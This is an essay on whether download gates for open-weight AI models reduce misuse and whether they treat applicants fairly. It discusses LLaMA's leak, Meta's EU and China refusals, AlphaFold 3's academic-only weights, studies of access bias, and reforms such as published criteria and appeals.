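Defenders of gates can accept nearly all of this and still reply that most misusers are not determined. Having to fill in a form, give a name and wait may put off someone acting on impulse. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an analysis by a British law firm, similarly argues that keeping weights closed makes things harder for less capable attackers but does very little against anyone who can train a model or steal one. A gate is a weaker measure than a closed model, so it should deter fewer people. Some casual misusers, such as those who want a ready-made image model, would never see the form.

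Another reply is that a gate creates a record of who downloaded the weights. If someone commits a crime with them, investigators can ask the developer for that record, and an approved researcher who knows this may be less tempted to leak. That should lower p, at least among people with jobs to lose. But a list of names does not show which of 4,000 recipients posted a file. To trace the leak, the developer would have to mark each copy differently, and the mark would have to survive later changes to the weights. *Beyond the Binary* expresses hope that better tracing and watermarking will eventually make riskier releases possible, but acknowledges that people can still get around current techniques. Records seem more useful against a careless recipient than against one who applied under a false name.

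The reply about delay has the most organized support. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce* (March 2024) recommended "precautionary friction", meaning small delays and testing in proportion to the risk of a release, instead of wholesale restrictions on open models. It also called for a strong bias toward access. The 23 signatories included Alondra Nelson, Dan Hendrycks and Helen Toner, as well as Solaiman and Rishi Bommasani, both mentioned above.

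The working group describes friction before the weights are widely available and controlled access mostly through online platforms, where users never receive the files. It was not proposing download gates as such, but a gate could serve the same purpose if it held while people used the time well, for example to test the model or prepare defenses. The signatories suggest using the time to build a shared database of the flaws that testers find, so that developers of similar models can check their own. They also warn that trial schemes may be slow and delay beneficial work.

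LLaMA's gate delayed wider access to the weights by a week, which is too short for much defensive work. A gate with fifty recipients might delay it by months, but Mishcon de Reya doubts that even closed weights change the long-term outcome, because capabilities spread anyway. That is a fair objection to treating a gate as a permanent solution, but it matters less if the aim is to fix a particular set of software flaws before attackers find them.

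### Verified downloads for researchers

*Beyond the Binary*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, bases its plan for researcher-only downloads on two medical databases. dbGaP is a US government collection of genetic and health studies, and UK Biobank holds health and genetic data on about half a million volunteers. The Centre says these databases ensure that only trusted users get access and that those users meet security standards.

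The paper uses the word "ensure" but gives no data on leaks or misuse at either database. The precedent therefore shows that an institution can vet researchers on a large scale, but not how well it can keep the data among approved users. Even a record free of leaks and misuse would only partly apply to AI models. Few people outside research have any use for a genetic dataset, while a powerful general model is useful to almost everyone, so more people would try to get hold of it and approved users would face more requests to share it.

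Still, this kind of gate meets the critics' objections better than Meta's did. Checking credentials makes false applications harder, and the scheme would cover models with few recipients and no good substitute, for which gates work best. The think tank admits that such schemes need continuing investment, monitoring and infrastructure. It also suggests sandboxes, controlled environments where researchers can work with a model without handling the raw weights. Sandboxes largely prevent redistribution, but users can do only what the host allows.

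### Critics who would not release the weights at all

Some critics think gates are too permissive. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain sort models into three tiers by capability, autonomy, field of use and demonstrated safety. They would leave the weights of simple educational models open to everyone. They accept gated downloads for the middle tier, with registration and identity checks for the more capable models. Weights in the top tier would not be publicly downloadable, and vetted organizations would use those models through a service that logs their activity and can cut off their access. Independent or public bodies would assign the tiers, so a developer could not decide alone that its model was safe enough for gated download.

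*Beyond the Binary* also raises the possibility that some models will become too capable for any safe form of open release. In a newsletter quoted by CyberScoop, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concluded from the LLaMA leak that each additional model in circulation means "rolling the dice" on someone discovering a dangerous feature.

These critics and the ones who call gates theater both think that a gate on a widely wanted model will leak, but they disagree about whether the developer should respond by dropping the gate or withholding the weights. The table supports withholding them when a single leak would be catastrophic. Even with only 50 recipients, the higher value of p gives a 5% chance of a leak, which is far too high for a model that could help someone start a pandemic. But another developer could publish an equivalent model, which would undermine withholding just as it would undermine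 a gate, and Toh and Jain's scheme would need cooperation between countries to avoid that.

### How common gates are, and what nobody has measured

Longpre and colleagues estimate that gated models made up about 3.6% of downloads in 2025. They describe gating as on the rise, which is true if one compares 2025 with all earlier years together. But the share of downloads going to models that only required users to accept conditions rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.3% in 2024, then fell to 2.4% in 2025. Gated models' small share of downloads may understate how much gates matter, because these models include major ones such as Llama.

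Longpre and colleagues counted downloads and did not try to measure misuse. No published study seems to have measured whether download gates reduce misuse, so both those who call gates theater and those who disagree rely on reasoning and a few cases like LLaMA. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing how often gated and ungated models of similar ability appear in criminal forums or police cases, or by tracking reports of abuse before and after a developer lifts a gate. A developer could also assign some applicants at random to a stricter form and count how many give up, though this would not show which of them intended harm.

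## Whom gates shut out, and whether that is fair

Gates also turn away people who mean no harm. Some live in the wrong country, some work for the wrong kind of organization or for none, and some never learn why the developer refused them. Whether a refusal is fair depends partly on its purpose. Keeping a dangerous model from criminals is a better reason for refusing someone than keeping a useful model from competitors. A developer has little choice if the law forbids it to serve someone.

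### Europeans and the Llama license

Under its terms for several Llama models, Meta withholds the multimodal versions, which handle images as well as text, from companies and individuals based in the EU. The exceptions listed on Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* page make little sense as safety measures. A programmer in Paris who works directly for an American company may use the models for that job, but not for a personal project. The American company may sell products built on the models to European customers, but its French subsidiary may not help build them.

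The programmer could misuse a model equally well in either role, so the rule can't do much to prevent misuse. The FAQ gives no reason for it, but in July 2024 Meta told Axios that it was keeping its multimodal models out of the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. The exclusion seems to come from caution about the law, so Europeans who object to it could direct some of their complaint at their regulators.

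### Applicants in China and SAM 3.1

SAM 3.1 is a Meta model that finds and tracks objects in images and video. Meta's *SAM 3.1* application form has a field for job title and records the applicant's location from their IP address. In 2026, several rejected applicants posted publicly on Hugging Face to ask Meta to reconsider. They included an undergraduate at Xidian University who wanted to label objects in public research datasets, a robotics researcher at Harbin Institute of Technology, an independent developer of 3D models, and an engineer at a Chongqing media company that makes short dramas. A doctoral researcher at Zhejiang University who studies wooden interiors and a master's student in Beijing wrote similar posts about the previous version, SAM 3.

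These are the applicants' own accounts, and they don't establish that Meta has a policy of refusing people in China. Applicants whom Meta approved had no reason to post, and one refused applicant, who was working on pictures of car wheels, didn't give a country. On Hugging Face's discussion page for SAM 3, one thread has a Chinese title about Chinese users getting rejected. Another is titled "Instant approval achieved merely by switching affiliation to a US university". If that is true, it suggests that affiliation strongly influenced approval and that nobody checked it.

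Trade controls may explain some of the refusals. Meta's *SAM License* (2025) grants rights worldwide, but only to users who are "not the target of Trade Controls", and forbids military uses. The US Commerce Department put Harbin Institute of Technology on its Entity List in 2020, accusing it of seeking American goods for Chinese military programs. Exporters need a license to send controlled items to anyone on that list, and the university's students soon lost access to the engineering software MATLAB. Meta would have had an obvious legal reason to refuse an applicant from the university.

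The same reason seems less likely to apply to a maker of short dramas, since the license does not exclude China as a country. Meta may be refusing more people than the law requires because checking each applicant is expensive, but that is a guess.

The refusals probably did little to improve safety. The license lets recipients redistribute the weights under the same terms, and someone has posted an "ungated mirror" of SAM 3 on Hugging Face itself.

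### AlphaFold 3 and the need for an institution

AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. Google DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a related company that uses it to discover drugs. When *Nature* published the paper in May 2024, scientists could use the model only through a website, and DeepMind released neither the code nor the weights.

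Ten scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, complained to *Nature* in a letter titled *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They wrote that the AlphaFold3 website allowed only ten predictions a day and could not handle new drug-like molecules, so nobody could test one of the paper's central claims. One of the ten had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. More than 1,000 scientists eventually signed the letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*. After the first 500 signatures, the developers promised to release the model within six months, with weights for academic use.

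Google DeepMind released the code for *AlphaFold 3* on 11 November, IndiaAI (2024) reported. Anyone can download the code for noncommercial use, but the weights require manual approval. Applicants must belong to a university, nonprofit, government body or other noncommercial organization, and link to a public page showing that it exists. They may not use the weights in commercial work, share them outside the organization or use the model's predictions to train a similar one. Access is "at Google's sole discretion", and the company aims to reply within two to three business days. Boston University tells its researchers to expect a wait of a few hours to a few days. Each applicant's copy of the weights contains a unique identifier, which could help the company trace a leak.

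It is unclear whether AlphaFold3's gate was for safety or for commerce. *Nature* told Retraction Watch (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind*, 2024) that it considers biosecurity, among other factors, when deciding whether authors must share code. But *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece published by ASBMB, points out that DeepMind never explicitly gave biosecurity as its reason. The company had defended the website as a balance between research access and protecting commercial interests, according to a *Nature* report excerpted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*.

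The terms fit the commercial explanation better, because a first-year student at any university may apply but a drug company with secure laboratories may not. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* set the same noncommercial limit for a model that interprets DNA, so this restriction seems to be the company's usual practice.

A commercial motive doesn't make the gate unfair. Wankowicz and colleagues accept that companies may profit from their inventions. They objected to a journal giving scientific credit to claims that other scientists could not check, and releasing the weights to academics largely met that objection. The release still excluded biotechnology start-ups and scientists between jobs. Meta's first LLaMA gate also required an affiliation, although it admitted industry laboratories.

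The people DeepMind excluded soon had alternatives. Baidu, ByteDance and the start-up Chai Discovery built their own versions from the published description before DeepMind released the weights. In November 2024, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, whose weights anyone can use commercially, and reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 3's. These replications removed most of whatever biosecurity value the gate had. But several groups had to spend months and a lot of computing power reproducing a model that already existed.

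### Refusals without reasons or appeal

Some applicants object mainly to not knowing the rules for access. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Systematic rejection for Llama models access*, a self-taught student in France said Meta had refused all their requests for Llama 3.0 and 3.1. The EU restriction doesn't explain the refusals, because those models handle only text. The student needed the models for a paid course and asked what the criteria were, whether applicants needed an institution and how to appeal. Another user replied that Hugging Face probably leaves such decisions to the developer. Nobody in the thread could name the criteria or a way to appeal.

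One refusal arrived in under 30 seconds, and the student concluded that no person had read the application. That seems likely, since Hugging Face lets developers process requests by script. In its FAQ, Meta invites people whose intended use the license prohibits to write in for individual consideration, but it describes no appeal for applicants who have been refused. Many of the SAM posts are requests for a "reset", because rejected applicants cannot apply again.

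The student switched to Qwen, an ungated Chinese model, and continued the course, so the harm was small. The refusal may have been correct under an unpublished Meta rule, but no one can tell without a stated reason.

### Evidence of bias in discretionary access

No published study seems to have tested whether download gates discriminate. The closest evidence comes from research on how scientists respond to requests for articles and data. *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles* (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that sent 34,000 emails from fictional PhD students to scientists with published papers. The researchers randomly varied each sender's apparent race, university and purpose, so they could attribute differences in the replies to those details.

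In the first experiment, researchers sent 18,000 emails to ask for a copy of a paywalled article. In the second, they sent 16,000 emails to ask for data that authors had promised to provide "upon request".

| Request | What differed | Share of emails that got a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Article | German, Nigerian or Pakistani sender | 14.8%, 11.4%, 10.8% |
| Dataset | White English or Black South African sender | 14.7%, 12.1% |
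| Dataset | University in England or South Africa | 14.4%, 12.5% |
| Dataset | University ranked 150–155 or 1001–1200 in the world | 14.5%, 12.4% |

The rank of the requester's university made no significant difference to requests for articles, and the stated purpose made none in either experiment. Of the authors who replied to a data request, 94.5% were positive regardless of who had asked, so the bias was in which requests authors ignored. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sharing data feels riskier than sharing an article, so authors rely more on the institution to judge whether they can trust the person asking. A few authors who replied asked for something in return, including one who wanted $1,000 in cryptocurrency.

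The reply rates are weak evidence about gates, because a busy professor can ignore an email, while a company that sets up an application form presumably means to process it. The cause of the bias is more likely to apply to gates. A reviewer who has to judge a stranger's trustworthiness from a name, a country and an employer, with no written criteria, is in much the same position as a professor with a data request. A click-through gate avoids this kind of bias because nobody reviews the requests. On a manual gate, a sign of it would be requests that stay pending for months.

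If developers let AI make these decisions, the bias may change direction. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) told five language models to act as a professor who could grant only one of two requests, one from the richer countries of the Global North and one from the Global South. They ran about 307,000 prompts covering 2,560 pairs of countries, three kinds of resource and four academic ranks. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the Southern applicant 87% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 80% and GPT-4o 75%. Two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3n, did so only 30% and 15% of the time.

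The large models mostly favored applicants from poor countries but showed little or no preference for the South when incomes were equal. Llama's answers also depended heavily on which applicant the prompt listed first. Claude occasionally refused to choose, usually on the grounds that deciding by nationality would be discrimination.

This applies only weakly to downloads. In a pilot test, every model approved every request when it considered each one separately, so AlDahoul and colleagues had to introduce scarcity to find any preference. Weights are not scarce, since approving one applicant takes nothing from another. The study is better evidence that a developer who automates its gate should test the model it uses, because two models can favor opposite groups.

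Researchers may also face obstacles after approval. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) used two AI-assisted reviews to examine the public terms of ten programs that give academics access to advanced AI through credits, accounts or computing time. Nine stated who was eligible, and five admitted only certain types of institution. Six did not state how long access would last, and the terms of eight or nine did not clearly show that a researcher could start using an award without further action by their institution.

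Lavinda, a chemist who had received 25 accounts for a research team, also tracked a request for permission to use them. The university required a review even for free AI tools. The request generated an automatic ticket but received no substantive answer during the 18-day study.

That is a single case, told by the person it happened to, and none of the ten programs was a download gate. It is still relevant to gates like AlphaFold 3's, which admit people through their institutions. Once approved, a researcher at a university with a legal office used to such terms can probably start the same week, but at a university without one, the approval might go unused.

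### Researchers in poorer countries

The Mozilla signatories called for broad access in general terms. Gomes (2026) makes a more specific case for it in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, arguing that most countries cannot train advanced models, so adapting someone else's weights is one of the few ways they can have AI that they control. Gomes cites research showing that only 30 countries host public cloud centers with GPUs, the chips used for AI. The United States and China together have 49 of these regional centers, and the other 28 countries have 52 combined. The United States alone has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters.

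Researchers in poorer countries can instead use closed models over the internet, at prices that are falling fast. Gomes objects that this leaves them dependent on a foreign company, sends their data abroad and gives them less scope to adapt a model to local languages and institutions. Gomes also argues that restrictions push people toward unsupervised channels. The student who switched to Qwen and the ungated mirror of SAM 3 are small examples of people getting around a gate, although neither seems to have done any harm.

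But removing a gate does not help people who lack the hardware to run the model. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Beyond Release* that running the largest Llama 3.1 model on one's own machines takes at least $200,000 worth of GPUs, while a model with 8 billion weights can run on a personal computer. A gate on a very large model may therefore make no practical difference to a poorly funded laboratory, while a gate on a small one could deny it a model it is able to run. Small models also tend to be less capable of serious harm, so strict gates on them are the hardest to justify.

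### The rule against discrimination

The Open Source Definition, which the nonprofit Open Source Initiative maintains, forbids open-source software licenses from discriminating against any person, group or field of work, including business. The official commentary allows a license to remind users of export laws but not to make those laws part of its own conditions.

By this standard, Llama's EU exclusion breaks the first rule, AlphaFold 3's ban on commercial use breaks the second, and the SAM License's trade-control clause goes further than the commentary allows. In its FAQ, Meta responds to the question of whether Llama is open source by describing the license as "bespoke" and commercial, without answering yes or no.

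The rule governs licenses, not download pages, so a developer could put a gate in front of a model with a fully open-source license. But such a license lets every recipient repost the model, so the first approved applicant could lawfully offer it to everyone without a gate. The Initiative's separate definition of open-source AI, published in October 2024, is stricter about access. It requires that people be able to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, which is hard to reconcile with manual approval.

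None of this proves that a gate is unfair, because the definitions only determine which products may be called open source, and a developer can avoid the charge of breaking them by not using the name. But the definitions do explain why some advocates would object to even a well-run gate, since those advocates see having to ask as a problem in itself.

### The argument that gating can broaden access

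Others in the open-source world see gates as a way to give more kinds of people access. In 2024, Hugging Face's *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration Request for Comments* distinguished the breadth of access (how varied the recipients are) from its scale (how many there are). Hugging Face wanted access to reach the people best placed to find a model's flaws, especially those with no ties to the developer. It suggested that gating could achieve this without a mass release if an "(independent)" organization granted access for "specific well-motivated research and development projects".

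Hugging Face, which supplies the gates, offered no evidence that one had broadened access in practice. Anyone who can get a model through a gate could also get it from an ungated release. So gating can broaden access only if the developer would otherwise have kept the model closed, or if the organization running the gate also seeks out people who would never have applied.

The first of these conditions is often realistic. Despite its limits, AlphaFold 3's gated release let academics go from ten predictions a day to as many as their computers could run. Hugging Face adds that a closed service may also hamper research by hiding the model's internal scores, replacing one version with another in the middle of a study or blocking a legitimate test as abuse. A researcher who gets through a gate avoids all of these problems, so for that person a gated model is far better than a closed one. Campaigners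 who attack gates should consider whether a developer would respond by opening the model or by withdrawing it.

### What a fairer gate would need

A fairer gate would start with published criteria. This is the easy part, since nine of the ten programs Lavinda examined already stated who was eligible. DeepMind's form also does so, although the words "sole discretion" let the company ignore its own criteria. Published criteria make it easier to lie on the form, but liars could also learn what to write from applicants who got in.

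Refused applicants also need a reason and a chance to respond to it. One line would often be enough. An applicant told "your university is on a trade-control list" would know that an appeal was pointless, and one told "we could not confirm your employer" would know what to send. Hugging Face could help by letting rejected applicants submit a corrected form.

Deadlines matter because the bias that Ibrahim and colleagues found took the form of unanswered applications. For a low-risk model, the gate could open automatically if the developer had not replied within, say, five days. Automatic approval would be reckless for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, so in that case a missed deadline should send the application to someone more senior.

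An appeal should go to someone who did not make the first decision. No committee could read every application for a popular model. Meta's *SAM 3.1* page recorded 79,176 downloads in a month, though one person can account for many of them. A committee might manage to hear the appeals, particularly if the reasons given for first decisions had already settled the simple ones. Lavinda recommends that universities name who decides, how long a decision should take and where a researcher can appeal.

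An independent decision-maker would be the most expensive of these changes. Meta and DeepMind judge applications for their own models, and any developer has some incentive to turn away competitors and critics. An outside body would lack that incentive, but it might be too cautious, because it would take the blame for misuse and gain nothing from good research. It would also need money and expertise, as the medical databases behind the verified-download proposal do, and it could not overrule trade law. Such a body makes sense for a few models with serious risks. For a model like SAM 3.1, a click-through gate that refuses only the people Meta must legally refuse would be simpler.
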